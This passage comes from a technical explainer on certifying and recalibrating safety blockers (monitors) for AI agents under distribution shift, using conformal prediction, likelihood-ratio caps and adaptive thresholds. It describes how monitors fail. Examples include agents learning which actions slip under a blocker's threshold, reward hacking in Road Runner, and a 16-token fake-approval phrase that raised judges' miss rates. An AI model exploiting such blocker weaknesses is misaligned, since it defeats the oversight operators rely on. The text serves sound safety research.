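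2. From these gaps they calculate a radius q. With 95% confidence, the pedestrian stays within q of the predicted path in at least 90% of runs under this policy.
3. They bound how much a new policy could displace the pedestrian by β × Δ, where Δ is the largest change in the car's control inputs at any moment and β is a sensitivity constant.
4. They plan a new policy that keeps the car safe against every pedestrian path within the larger radius q + β × Δ.
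5. The car drives under the new policy, and the developers start again with fresh data.

Step 4 is circular because the new policy depends on the radius and the radius depends on the new policy. The developers can search for the smallest radius that is consistent with the policy it produces, or use a formula that assumes a limit on how much the planned policy changes per unit of radius. Multiplying that limit by β gives the "closed-loop gain", which measures how strongly a change in the radius feeds back on itself. The formula requires a gain below 1, and the proof that the radius settles requires a gain below 1/3.

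The constant β is the furthest the pedestrian's path can shift per unit of change in the car's controls. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive it from Lipschitz constants, which cap how much the next positions of the car and the pedestrian can change when their current positions or the controls change. These caps compound over time. If a shift in the pedestrian's position can carry over in full to the next step but not grow, 50 steps contribute a factor of 50 to β. If it can grow by 10% a step, they contribute a factor of about 1,160. A real pedestrian's reactions are unknown, so someone has to assume the caps or estimate β from data. The paper allows an estimate, but its theory relies on a true upper bound.

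In the car simulation, the pedestrian stayed within the radius in about 90% of runs, as intended, while the radius shrank and settled near 0.78. When the researchers recalibrated on fresh data but left out β × Δ, that share fell almost to zero in the early rounds before recovering. This is good evidence that recalibrating on the old policy's data is not enough when the policy is about to change.

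A second simulation, with one quadcopter flying among five others, is less informative because the versions without a margin also had no collisions. The researchers attribute this to the other quadcopters, which had learned to avoid collisions. With the margin, the radius shrank from 8 metres to about 1 and settled, although the convergence proof did not cover this case because the closed-loop gain was 0.6.

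The margin in this method covers only one policy update, because each round starts with new data. A blocker therefore needs a new set of catastrophic proposals after every update, and a 0.1% target requires about 3,000 of them even with the exact binomial calculation that Cherenson and Panagou use. Developers who skip the new data have to add each update's margin to the previous ones, which lowers the threshold further with every update.

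### Finding a limit for an agent that uses tools

If a car's controls change slightly, the laws of motion limit how much the outcome can change. No similar limit is obvious for an agent that writes text and calls tools. A slight change in its probabilities can replace one action with a completely different one, and the scores of the two actions may not be close.

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, try to supply a limit for agents that retrieve documents and call tools. Their system scores a whole run of the agent and either accepts the result or intervenes. They describe each run by a list of numerical features and measure drift by the Wasserstein distance W, the least average distance runs must move in feature space to turn one distribution into the other. Unlike total variation, W is small when many runs move a little. They assume that the risk in deployment differs from the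 risk on the weighted calibration data by at most L × W, for some constant L. Under this assumption, the risk in deployment is, with high confidence, at most the target plus L × W.

An operator knows neither L nor W. Opoku and Banahene estimate L from how steeply failure rates changed with the features during calibration, taking the 90th or 95th percentile of the observed slopes. They replace W with the distance between the average features of the two sets of runs. Both estimates can be too low, because a tenth of the observed slopes are steeper than the 90th percentile, and two distributions can have the same average and still be far apart. They describe the bound as a reporting tool and not "a magic certificate", and warn that a low drift score can mislead if the features don't capture a new kind of failure.

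Their own audit shows how loose the estimated margin can be. In a simulated stream of tasks where retrieval and tools became less reliable, the target risk was 8% and the median margin after the shift was 67.5 percentage points. The realised risk was only 0.3%, but the system intervened in 97.7% of runs. The risk measure counts a run with an intervention as harmless, so the realised risk could not have exceeded 2.3%, however bad the drift. About one in eight of the runs without an intervention failed.

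The drift-aware method did better in a test with a working agent that searched public text and used a simple counting tool. Its risk after the shift was 5.5%, below the 8% target, while a version that ignored drift had a risk of 22.9%. It achieved this by intervening in 86% of the shifted tasks. This result supports being more cautious when runs look unfamiliar, but it does not show that L × W was a valid limit.

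Ray defines a margin for a more specific disturbance, an attacker who changes the text a blocker reads but not the action or its true label. The attacker might insert a limited number of tokens (words or parts of words) into a tool's output. Let η be the most that such changes can raise the chance of missing a violation, at any threshold. If calibration on undisturbed examples limits the chance of an unsafe episode to δ, the chance under attack over an episode of H steps is at most δ + H × η, or 1 if that sum exceeds 1. η is multiplied by H because the attacker can interfere at every step.

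Ray also shows how to allow for the disturbance in advance. Developers can calibrate each step to a miss rate of δ/H − η instead of the usual δ/H, but only if they have verified that η is below δ/H. In the running example, if the steps are one month's 100 catastrophic proposals and δ is 5%, the whole allowance per proposal is 0.05%, and η must be smaller than that. An η of 0.1% would add ten percentage points to the month's risk.

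To test how large the effect of such an attack can be, Ray added one 16-token phrase claiming an administrator's prior approval to 35 malicious instructions. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the eleven judges tested. The smallest of those increases is 400 times the allowance in the example. Ray cautions that a result at one threshold neither certifies nor refutes calibration with a margin, and a blocker with a much lower threshold might be harder to fool. But the tightened calibration requires proof that η is no larger than the developers assumed. No number of failed attacks can provide that proof, because an attack can only show that η is at least a certain size.

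## Reweighting the evidence and limiting how far the agent may change

A safety margin has to cover every change up to some limit, and that limit is hard to prove. Developers who retrain an agent can often measure the part of the shift that comes from retraining, because they have both the old and new policies and can compute how probable a given action is under each. If the new policy proposes an action ten times as often as the old one did, they can count each certification example of that action ten times. They can also use these probabilities to limit the new policy to changes that the old examples can support.

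### Counting old examples at their new frequency

Statisticians call this kind of counting importance weighting. Let ℓ(s, a) be the loss from action a in situation s, for instance 1 for a miss and 0 for anything else. The new policy's average loss in that situation is a sum over all actions, and multiplying and dividing each term by the old policy's probability gives:

Σ π_new(a | s) × ℓ(s, a) = Σ π_old(a | s) × [π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)] × ℓ(s, a)

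The right-hand side is an average over the old policy's actions, with each loss multiplied by the likelihood ratio in brackets. Developers can therefore estimate the new policy's loss from records of the old one, before the new policy acts.

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, obtained a bound rather than just an estimate by changing one step of the ranking argument. Suppose we pool the n certification examples with the new case and ignore which is which. Under exchangeability, each of the n + 1 cases is equally likely to be the new one. After a shift, cases that have become more common are more likely to be the new one.

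To see by how much, let p be the probability density of a case in certification and q its density in deployment. If example i is the newcomer, the density of the whole pool is q for example i multiplied by p for each of the others. That equals the ratio w_i = q/p for example i, multiplied by p for every case in the pool. The second factor is the same whichever case is the newcomer, so only the ratio matters:

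chance that example i is the newcomer = w_i / (w_1 + … + w_{n+1})

If a blocker's threshold is the lowest certified score, the chance of a miss is therefore at most the lowest-scoring case's share of the total weight. With equal weights, this bound is again 1/(n+1).

The developers do not need to know how much retraining has changed the overall number of catastrophic proposals. The change multiplies the weight of every catastrophic proposal by the same unknown factor, which cancels when they divide each weight by the total.

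Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from NASA airfoils, using prediction intervals that should contain the true value 90% of the time. They created the shift by resampling the test data, so they knew the true ratios. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary intervals contained the true value 82.2% of the time after the shift, while weighted intervals did so 90.8% of the time.

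They then repeated the test without the true ratios, training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and using its odds as the weights. This gave 91.0%. The results are good evidence that weighting works when developers know the ratios or can learn them from five measurements per case. The ratios are much harder to learn for an agent's actions, which may be texts of any length. Even with the airfoils, one type of classifier gave about 2% of inputs a 100% probability of being new. That made their weights infinite, so the researchers had to cap the probability at 99%.

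### Three examples that count as three hundred

In the running example, suppose that one kind of catastrophic proposal made up 3 of the 3,000 certification cases and makes up 10% of cases after retraining. Each of those 3 examples gets a weight of 10%/0.1%, or 100, and each of the other 2,997 gets a weight of about 0.9. Angelopoulos and colleagues also illustrate weighting with two groups whose frequencies change.

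Uneven weights make a sample less informative. A common rule of thumb, which Tibshirani and colleagues use, gives the effective sample size as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here that is 3,000²/32,432, or about 278. In the airfoil test, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction with only the effective number of examples varied from split to split about as much as that of the weighted method with all of them. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) describes this as a loss of reliability, because the coverage a developer gets depends more on which examples happen to be drawn.

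The figure of 278 is too optimistic for the blocker. By the rule of three, 278 examples without a miss would give an upper bound of about 1.1% on the miss rate. But the developers have only three examples of the growing kind. Even with no misses among them, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate for that kind is 63%. Since that kind makes up a tenth of catastrophic proposals after the shift, it could add 6.3 percentage points to the overall rate. The average bound also gets worse. A proposal of the growing kind can get through only if it scores below all three certified examples of its kind, which has a chance of at most one in four. That could contribute as much as 2.5 percentage points, compared with 0.033% before the shift.

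One general way to get a PAC bound from weighted data is to discard examples at random so that the rest match the new mix. The developers would keep all 3 examples of the growing kind and each of the others with a probability of 0.9%, which leaves about 30. If the blocker misses none of those 30, an ordinary PAC bound on its miss rate is 9.5%. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) compares this approach with bounds that use the weights directly. In one of its examples, the ratio is about 21 for one group and 0.99 for everything else, so any bound that scales with the largest ratio treats the calibration set as about 21 times smaller. The paper also studies how to clip the largest ratios, since the best method depends on how extreme they are.

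The simple weighted estimate would not show any of this. The blocker stopped all 3,000 examples, so every recorded loss is zero, and remains zero when multiplied by a weight of 100. The weights are more useful for deciding which examples to collect. If the blocker stopped about 300 examples of the growing kind without a miss, that kind's contribution would fall to 0.1 percentage points. The agent now proposes ten of them a month, so waiting for 300 would take two and a half years, but the developers know which kind to simulate instead.

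Weighting fails for a kind of action that the certification set could never have contained. The ratio's denominator is then zero, a case that the theorem of Tibshirani and colleagues excludes. The calculation may still run without an error, because a sum over old records leaves out whatever the old policy never did. In the earlier example of a new task, if the old policy never proposed the new kind of action, the reweighted records would include none of the blocker's misses on it.

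### When the new policy depends on the old data

The argument so far assumes that the new policy does not depend on the certification examples. Even if the developers never train the agent on those examples, its policy can depend on them indirectly. The lowest-scoring of the 3,000 examples sets the blocker's threshold, and an agent that trains behind the blocker may learn which actions get past that threshold.

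In *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) call this pattern feedback covariate shift. Their main application is protein engineering. An engineer measures how well some proteins work, fits a model to the measurements, and uses the model to propose proteins that should work better. The choice of new proteins therefore depends on the earlier measurements, but the relationship between a protein and how well it works stays the same.

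Their solution computes each weight differently. For each old example, the engineer imagines swapping it with the new case, so that the new case was in the data and the old example came later. The weight is the probability that a design procedure using those altered data would propose the old example, divided by that example's original probability. With these weights, the coverage guarantee holds again for any prediction model and any number of examples. A developer in the running example who followed this method literally would have to retrain the agent about 3,000 times, once for each swap.

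The guarantee also becomes less informative as new designs move away from the training data. *Is novelty predictable?* (2023) notes that in protein design, the method's confidence sets grow with this distance. For a blocker, the equivalent is a lower threshold and more false blocks.

*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) extends the approach to many rounds, in which each policy depends on all the earlier data. Computing the exact weights requires summing the probabilities of every possible ordering of the cases. Ten cases already have 3.6 million orderings, so anyone using the method at scale has to approximate the weights.

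These methods assess how far to trust a given new policy, but developers usually want to choose one. They might estimate the risk of many candidates from the same data and deploy the most capable one that looks safe. This selection favours candidates whose risk the data happen to understate. If each of 20 unsafe candidates independently has a 5% chance of looking safe by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one does.

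### A cap on the likelihood ratio

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, a paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, make the choice of policy part of the calibration. Their procedure has five steps:

1. The developers start with a safe reference policy, meaning one whose average loss is already within a tolerance α. They record its actions and losses, and set some of the records aside for calibration.
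2. They train a new policy by any method they like.
3. They define a constrained policy that gives each action a probability proportional to the smaller of π_new(a | s) and β × π_safe(a | s). The number β caps the likelihood ratio between the two policies.
4. They try values of β from the smallest upwards. For each value, they reweight the calibration losses to match the constrained policy, and add an imaginary next action with the largest possible weight and the worst possible loss. When the weighted average exceeds α, they stop and keep the last cap that passed.
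5. At run time, they draw an action from the new policy and accept it with probability β × π_safe/π_new, or with certainty if that number is above 1. If they reject the action, they draw again.

The constrained policy is the safe policy when the cap is very small and the new policy when it is very large. Step 5 is rejection sampling, so the developers don't have to compute the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. When the cap is small, drawing from the safe policy with a matching acceptance rule wastes fewer draws. Rejected draws do not enter the agent's context, so they don't give it a reason to try something else, whereas a visible block can.

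Suppose the developers in the running example apply this to catastrophic proposals alone, with a tolerance of 0.1%. They have already set the blocker's threshold using other data, and the blocker stops all 3,000 catastrophic proposals recorded from the safe policy. The recorded losses are all zero, so only the imaginary next proposal contributes any loss. Its share of the total weight reaches the 0.1% tolerance at a cap of about 2.7. Under that cap, the growing kind makes up 0.3% of catastrophic proposals instead of 10%. The sampler accepts every draw of the other kinds but only 2.7% of the draws of the growing kind.

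### Why a tighter cap is not always safer

The procedure builds on conformal risk control, a method that adjusts a setting, such as a threshold, until the average loss is within a tolerance. The original proof compares the setting that developers choose from the calibration data with an ideal setting that also takes the next case into account. The chosen setting is always at least as cautious as the ideal one, so it is at least as safe if more caution never increases the loss.

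A blocker's threshold meets that condition, because lowering it never lets more catastrophic proposals through. A cap on the policy doesn't meet it, because the cap changes how often the agent takes each action, while the loss from that action stays the same. Tightening the cap makes the agent act more like the safe policy, which may sometimes do worse than the new policy would have, so the risk can rise as well as fall.

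Prinster and colleagues give a small counterexample in which the old guarantee fails for losses that rise and fall in this way, even if developers search from the cautious end. It has three cases and four possible settings. Whichever case comes last, the method uses the other two to choose the setting at which that last case has its greatest possible loss. The average loss is then one and a half times the tolerance.

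Their new proof accounts for this with an extra term:

average loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε

B is the largest possible loss. ε measures how unstable the chosen cap is, as the average relative change in the cap when a different example replaces one of the calibration examples. The proof works because doubling the cap can at most double or halve the probability of any action, so if replacing an example barely changes the cap, it also barely changes the risk.

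This extra term is a problem for very strict tolerances because it does not shrink with α. For misses, B is 1. If ε is 1%, a tolerance of 20% becomes 20.8%, a minor increase, but a tolerance of 0.1% becomes about 1.1%, eleven times what the developers asked for.

### Tolerances in the experiments

The strictest tolerances that Prinster and colleagues tested were in medical question answering. They took answers from the language model GPT-3.5-Turbo, split into single claims, and removed the claims for which the model's confidence was low. The loss was the share of the remaining claims that were false. At every tolerance they set, from 0.5% to 10%, the average loss over 25 random splits stayed at or below the tolerance. The method also kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives, and often many more.

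However, this experiment tested the new treatment of losses that rise and fall, not the cap on a policy. The calibration and test questions came from a random split of one dataset, so there was no distribution shift. The result is evidence that the method can meet a 0.5% tolerance when the data are exchangeable.

In the second experiment, the policy did shift. A learning program chose which records to label next from three datasets, on robot arms, airfoils and medical spending. The researchers marked unusual records as likely to break a constraint, and the program tended to select those records because its predictions for them were the least certain. With a cap on how far the policy could change, the rate of violations stayed at the 20% target while the program's predictions improved. Each run began with about ten calibration examples, which gave the imaginary worst-case action a weight of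 at least 1/11, so no tolerance below 9% was possible at the start.

The third experiment most resembles an agent that keeps training. A small language model generated sequences for a synthetic puzzle that imitates the design of biological molecules, and further training rewarded the better ones. Without a cap, the share of invalid sequences soon rose above 80%. The cap controlled that share. Runs with tolerances above 60% also found slightly better sequences than runs without a cap, probably because they wasted fewer attempts. In another test, on a two-dimensional optimisation problem, the cap kept violations well below a 40% target, while the standard method exceeded it.

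These results support the claim that a cap can control the risk from a changing policy without necessarily making the agent worse at its task. However, the risk targets were much looser than catastrophes require. The strictest target under a changing policy was 20%, which is 200 times the 0.1% in the running example.

The gap is wider still if the developers count losses as the paper does, per action rather than per catastrophic proposal. In the running example, 100 of every million actions are catastrophic proposals, so a 0.1% miss rate among them is one miss in ten million actions. The imaginary worst-case action alone would then require about ten million labelled actions, which is everything the agent does in ten months. The guarantee is also an average over calibration sets, so it does not protect the operator of a single blocker as a PAC bound would.

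### What the developers can and cannot compute

The likelihood ratio between two policies corrects only for changes in P(a | s), so it does not account for new tasks, which change P(s), or for changes in the overseer's standard. Prinster and colleagues assume a stable distribution of situations and accept that developers may have to recalibrate or tolerate a gap in the guarantee if that distribution starts to shift.

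For an agent that works in many steps, the new policy changes P(s), because the agent's early actions determine which situations it meets later. Developers can avoid this problem by treating a whole run as a single action, but then they must multiply the ratios of all its steps. If the agent is a language model, the ratios of the tokens within one action also multiply. If the new policy makes each of 100 tokens 5% more probable, the ratio for the whole text is about 131.

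*Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (2024) calls knowledge of the ratio the key assumption of weighted conformal prediction. An agent that reasons in writing before it acts can reach the same action through a huge number of chains of reasoning, and the probability of the action is the sum over all of them. Developers can make this probability computable by counting the reasoning as part of the action, but the ratios then become more extreme. Prinster and colleagues suggest estimating the ratio when developers cannot compute it, but they point out that estimation error nullifies the guarantee. Their exact guarantee does not strictly cover their own experiments with the cap, because they had to approximate the weights.

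The ratio also has the wrong denominator for examples that people wrote by hand or took from another agent, because the reference policy did not produce them. Developers can therefore reweight only the reference policy's own catastrophic proposals, and a safe policy may make very few. If it makes 10 a month instead of 100, collecting 3,000 takes 25 years. Developers could use a reference policy that proposes catastrophes often and rely on the blocker to stop them. The policy and blocker together might still meet the tolerance, but showing that they do would require solving the original certification problem.

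Defenders of the cap have a good answer to the objection about unseen cases. If the safe policy never takes an action, the constrained policy gives it a probability of zero, so the infinite ratio cannot arise. If the safe policy takes it very rarely, the cap keeps it rare. The agent is therefore limited to actions the evidence covers. When there is too little evidence to pass any cap, the developers keep the safe policy, so they forgo an improvement in the agent but take on no new risk.

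This answer is convincing for changes that come from the agent's own training, which are also the most likely to lead the agent to the blocker's errors. In the Road Runner experiment by Saunders and colleagues, a cap might have stopped the agent from using a rare trick routinely. It would also have slowed the learning of useful new behaviour, since the cap applies to every action that the safe policy rarely took. Developers can let the agent change further by making each constrained policy the reference for the next round, but the caps multiply. Five rounds with a cap of 2.7 allow an action to become more than 140 times as probable, so each round needs its own calibration data. The fallback is also only as safe as the reference policy, and in the running example the evidence for that policy's safety is the original certificate.

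## Recalibrating the threshold from observed errors

An operator who learns of every miss can correct the blocker's threshold without knowing the limit on the shift that safety margins require or the likelihood ratio that reweighting requires. The operator lowers the threshold if misses become more frequent than the target allows. If misses become rarer, the operator can raise it again to reduce false blocks. The same correction works whether the shift comes from a drifting environment, a new task or a retrained agent, so nobody has to model the cause.

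### A rule that works for any sequence

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, turned this idea into an algorithm with a proof. They wrote it for prediction sets, but it carries over to a blocker. The operator keeps a working level α_t and sets the threshold so that a fraction α_t of the certified catastrophic examples would score below it. After each catastrophic proposal, the level changes:

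α_{t+1} = α_t + γ × (α − err_t)

Here α is the target miss rate, γ is a fixed step size, and err_t is 1 if the blocker missed the proposal and 0 if it caught it. A lower level means a stricter blocker. The blocker stops everything if the level is below zero and nothing if it is above one.

With a target of 10% and a step of 0.1, each catch raises the level by 1 percentage point and each miss lowers it by 9. A short run might look like this:

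| Catastrophic proposal | Level | Outcome | Next level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | caught | 11% |
| 2 | 11% | missed | 2% |
| 3 | 2% | missed | −7% |
| 4 to 10 | −7% rising to −1% | caught, because the blocker stops everything | 0% |
| 11 to 20 | 0% rising to 9% | caught | 10% |

The level ends where it started, and the blocker has missed exactly 2 of 20 proposals, or 10%. Under the update rule, the level changes by γ × (αT − number of misses) over T proposals, so it returns to its starting value only if the number of misses equals αT.

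The level also can't wander far. Below zero, the blocker misses nothing, so the level rises. Above one, it misses every catastrophic proposal, so the level falls. Each update is smaller than γ, which keeps the level between −γ and 1 + γ. Dividing by γT gives the bound:

|misses/T − α| ≤ (max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (γT)

This argument doesn't use probability, so the bound holds for every sequence of proposals and every T, even if the agent chooses its proposals in response to the threshold. An agent that searches for the blocker's errors, as the one in Road Runner did, can't push the long-run miss rate above the target. Neither a margin nor reweighting guarantees this against an agent that learns.

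However, the rule needs the correct label for every catastrophic proposal, whether the blocker caught or missed it, before the next one arrives. Gibbs and Candès leave delayed labels as an open problem.

### How fast to react

They tested the rule with a 10% target and a step of 0.005. In one test, they predicted the volatility of 12 stocks from past prices. A fixed level failed clearly on some, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive level performed well on all 12. In another test, they predicted votes in about 3,000 American counties, in an order that imitated how results arrive from east to west on election night. Coverage with a fixed level fell sharply as the count moved from one time zone to the next, but with the adaptive level it stayed near 90%.

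A large step size γ lets the threshold follow a shift quickly but makes it jump about, while a very small one makes it behave like a fixed threshold. Gibbs and Candès analyse this trade-off for an environment that moves between hidden states. They bound the mean squared gap between the current miss rate and the target by the sum of two terms. The first grows with the drift and shrinks as the step size grows, and the second is roughly γ/2 in the ideal case.

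At a step of 0.005, the second term alone allows a typical gap of 5 percentage points, even with no drift. That is half of a 10% target but fifty times a 0.1% target. Reducing the gap to 0.1 points would require a step of 0.000002. With that step and a starting level of 0.1%, the blocker could accumulate about 500 more misses than the target allows before the rule made it block everything.

The best step size depends on how fast the environment is changing, which the operator doesn't know. Gibbs and Candès therefore run several copies of the rule in parallel, each with its own step size (*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, 2023). After each case, they work out the level at which the prediction would only just have been right, and give each copy a loss based on its distance from that level. The loss for a copy that was too lax is (1 − α)/α times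 the loss for one that was too strict by the same amount, or 999 times at a 0.1% target. Copies with low recent losses gain weight, and the method picks one at random in proportion to the weights. It also gives every copy a small share of the total weight after each case, so that a copy with a large step size can take over after a sudden change.

This uses near misses as well as misses, which helps when misses are rare. The method still has two settings, but the paper gives a way to choose them without knowing the shift.

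Jun and Ohn (2026), in *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift*, speed up the recovery by recomputing the errors on past cases whenever new data arrive, so that the calibration set matches the latest model. Their prediction intervals were up to about 30% narrower than those of existing online methods, with coverage close to the target. The shortcut that makes this fast enough to use works for certain regression models, such as kernel ridge regression, but not for a typical neural blocker.

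### One miss and eight months of blocking

In the running example, suppose the operator sets the target and the starting level at 0.1% and keeps the step at 0.005. The bound on the gap between the miss rate and the target is then 200.8/T. It falls to 0.1 percentage points after about 200,800 labelled catastrophic proposals, which takes 167 years at 1,200 a year.

This figure makes the rule look worse than it is, because nearly all of the deviation it allows is toward too few misses. The level can't fall below −γ, and that alone limits the number of misses to 0.001 × T + 1.2. The operator would see at most two misses in the first year, whatever the agent did.

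The problem is that the rule achieves this by blocking every action for a long time after a miss. A single miss takes the level from 0.1% to about −0.4%, and each catch raises it by only 0.0005 percentage points. The blocker therefore stops everything until the agent has made another 799 catastrophic proposals, and the level needs 999 catches to return to where it started. At 100 catastrophic proposals a month, the total block lasts eight months and stops about eight million acceptable actions. If the operator switches the agent off instead, no proposals arrive and the level never recovers.

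A smaller step avoids the shutdown after one miss, but not necessarily after two. With a step of 0.001, the first miss leaves the level just above zero and the threshold at the lowest certified score. Suppose the agent has found a new kind of catastrophic proposal that scores below all 3,000 certified examples, so that no threshold taken from those examples will stop it. The next such proposal is a second miss, and the blocker then stops all actions until the agent has made 998 more catastrophic proposals. As long as the agent keeps making proposals of this kind, the rule alternates between letting them through and blocking all actions, and the average miss rate is still 0.1%.

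Gibbs and Candès credit an early version of this objection to Bastani and colleagues, who pointed out in 2022 that the method might reach its target by alternating between too lax and too strict without ever finding the right level. They report evidence that their newer method did not do this on their data. They also recommend updating the scores and the calibration set with recent cases. For a blocker, that would let the score of a missed proposal lower the threshold, so the blocker could catch similar proposals without stopping everything else. But this helps only after the first miss, and only if such proposals score higher than most acceptable actions.

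A long-run average also allows misses to cluster. In the running example, each catch makes the blocker slightly more permissive. After five years without a miss, the level would have risen from 0.1% to 3.1%, and the rule would allow seven misses in a row before it blocked every proposal. Seven misses in about 6,000 proposals is close to the target rate, but if each miss is a catastrophe, the five years without one do not make up for them. An agent whose behaviour changes after a long calm period would also do so when the blocker is at its most permissive.

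### The price of holding to an average

Some of this instability is unavoidable. In *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) ask what a method gives up when nothing has shifted to guarantee its long-run average under any conditions. Their constraint limits the gap between the number of errors and the target, αT, to κ × T^(1−β), where κ is a constant and β runs from 0 to 1, with higher values being stricter. Adaptive conformal inference with a constant step satisfies the strictest version, β = 1, in which the gap never exceeds κ.

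They compare each method with an ideal one that knows the distribution and has an error probability of exactly α on every case. Even the ideal method's error count typically differs from αT by about √(α(1 − α)T) because of chance. If β is above 1/2, the constraint eventually allows less deviation than this, so a method that obeys it must sometimes depart from the ideal one. Gui and colleagues prove that the number of departures grows at least as fast as T^β. If β is 1/2 or less, the constraint doesn't change the growth rate, because learning the distribution from data already causes about √T departures.

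At β = 1, the departures therefore make up a roughly constant share of all cases, no matter how long the method runs or how stable the environment is. An operator who wants the tightest long-run average has to accept a threshold that never settles. Shrinking the steps over time lets the threshold settle, but weakens the guarantee and slows the response to a late shift.

They also construct a method that achieves the best possible rate. It uses ordinary conformal prediction until one more error would break the upper limit, and then returns a set containing every answer. If one more correct prediction would break the lower limit, it returns an empty set, which guarantees an error. For a blocker, returning the full set means stopping everything, and returning the empty set means deliberately letting a catastrophic proposal through.

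No operator would want the second, and nobody needs it. An appendix allows different limits on the two sides and shows that if only the limit on too many errors is tight, the departures grow no faster than √T. That helps blockers, but the measure leaves out false blocks. If a blocker's true miss rate is 0.1%, blocking everything over 1,000 catastrophic proposals prevents one miss on average. At this agent's pace, the rule blocks ten months of the agent's work for each miss it prevents in this way.

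### A shield that learns from prediction errors

Recalibration is more practical when the system can observe the error constantly. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) uses recalibration in a filter for simulated robots whose mass, friction, damping, inertia and gravity change between episodes. The robot can't observe these values, so a model infers their effect from recent movements and predicts where each candidate action would lead.

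When the robot is near a hazard, the shield samples several actions from the robot's policy and predicts the next state for each. It accepts an action if the predicted clearance from the hazard exceeds the required distance by at least 2Γ, where Γ is a bound on the prediction error. If no action passes, it takes the one with the largest predicted clearance. Adaptive conformal inference adjusts Γ as the robot moves, aiming for the true error to exceed Γ in 2% of steps. Every step provides a new label because the robot soon observes its actual next state.

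Kwon and colleagues tested the shield on two robots, Point and Car, in four tasks: reaching a goal, pressing a button, pushing an object and moving in a circle. They compared it with six safe-learning algorithms (Saute, PPO-Lag, RCPO, CPO, CUP and USL), which received the true values of the hidden parameters. Their full method combines the shield with a change to training that discourages risky actions.

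RCPO, which penalises violations during learning, broke the safety constraint in 0.6% to 2.5% of steps, depending on the task. Adding the full method lowered that rate in 19 of 32 combinations of robot, task and number of sampled actions. For the Point robot's goal task, the rate fell from 2.5% to between 2.0% and 2.3%, but in the button task, three of the four settings raised it from 1.7% to 2.0% or more. Each figure comes from only three training runs, so many of these differences could be chance.

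The largest improvement was over PPO-Lag, which also penalises violations. On the Point robot's circle task, the full method reduced the violation rate from PPO-Lag's 13.4% to between 2.0% and 4.3%. But the training change alone reduced it to 2.2%, so this result is not evidence for recalibration. The shield helped more on the Car robot's circle task, where the training change reduced the violation rate from 2.6% to 1.7% and adding the shield reduced it to between 0.9% and 1.5%.

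Kwon and colleagues report that the full method kept a good balance between reward and violations in further tests with more obstacles and physical parameters outside the training range.

The 2% target limits how often the prediction error exceeds Γ, not how often violations occur. Their theorem bounds the long-run share of unsafe steps at δ + ε(1 − δ), where δ is the 2% and ε is the share of steps at which no action passes the check. If no action passed at one step in ten, the ceiling would be 11.8%. The theorem also assumes that the prediction error stays within Γ with 98% probability at each step, but adaptive conformal inference guarantees only the long-run frequency. This difference matters little for a long-run average. An unsafe step requires either a large prediction error or the absence of a passing action, so adding the two shares gives a ceiling of δ + ε, which is only slightly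 higher. Neither ceiling covers the first 100 steps of each episode, when the shield collects calibration data and does not yet apply Γ.

### Precursors of a catastrophe

This suggests an answer to the objection about rare and irreversible errors. The operator can recalibrate on a precursor, a frequent and reversible event that comes before a catastrophe. If the catastrophe is an agent sending customer records to an outsider, a precursor might be the agent requesting access to records its task doesn't require. The operator can revoke the access, label the case and adjust the threshold for such requests before any records leave the company.

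The arithmetic is much more favorable here. Suppose the agent makes 10,000 such requests a month and the operator sets a target miss rate of 1%, with a step of 0.005. One miss lowers the level from 1% to about 0.5%, so that miss alone does not force the blocker to stop everything. The level recovers after 99 catches, or about seven hours. From the day the rule starts, total misses never exceed 1% of requests by more than three misses, although a later period that follows one with few misses can contain a larger excess.

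The operator, though, wants to limit the number of catastrophes, which is the number of missed precursors times the share of them that lead to a catastrophe. Recalibration controls only the number of missed precursors. At the 1% target, the blocker misses 100 requests a month. If one in 1,000 of those leads to a catastrophe, there is one catastrophe every ten months on average, the same as with 100 catastrophic proposals a month and a miss rate of 0.1%. If the agent changes so that one in twenty does, there are five a month on average, even though the miss rate for requests is still 1%.

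The link from precursor to catastrophe therefore has to meet two conditions. Every catastrophe must pass through the precursor, and the share of missed precursors that lead to a catastrophe must stay low as the agent and its surroundings change.

Geometry satisfies the first condition for the robots, because a robot with a large enough predicted clearance can collide only if the prediction was badly wrong. Software permissions could do the same for a tool-using agent if the system refuses to send any record the agent hasn't requested access to. Without such a barrier, an agent that gains from the catastrophe may learn to cause it without the precursor occurring first.

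The second condition is harder to establish from data. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 missed requests lead to a catastrophe, the operator would need about 3,000 missed requests with no catastrophe among them. At 100 a month, collecting them would take two and a half years, as long as the original certification set took. However, the operator can reduce this share somewhat by noticing missed requests and revoking the access sooner, which leaves the agent less time to send anything.

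## Testing continually and withdrawing the certificate

Recalibration moves a blocker's threshold after each observed error, but it doesn't test whether the certificate is still true. An operator could instead treat the certificate's claim, such as "the miss rate is at most 0.1%", as a hypothesis. The operator would test it on later catastrophic proposals for as long as anyone relies on it, and withdraw the certificate once the evidence against it is strong enough. Like recalibration, this needs labels for catastrophic proposals, including the ones the blocker missed, and those labels may be hard to get.

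### Why repeated ordinary tests raise false alarms

An ordinary statistical test limits the chance of a false alarm for a single look at the data. Suppose an operator tests each month's data with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the certificate is true and the months are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%. If the operator instead pools all the data so far and repeats a standard test after every new case, a false alarm is certain eventually when the miss rate is exactly at the certified limit.

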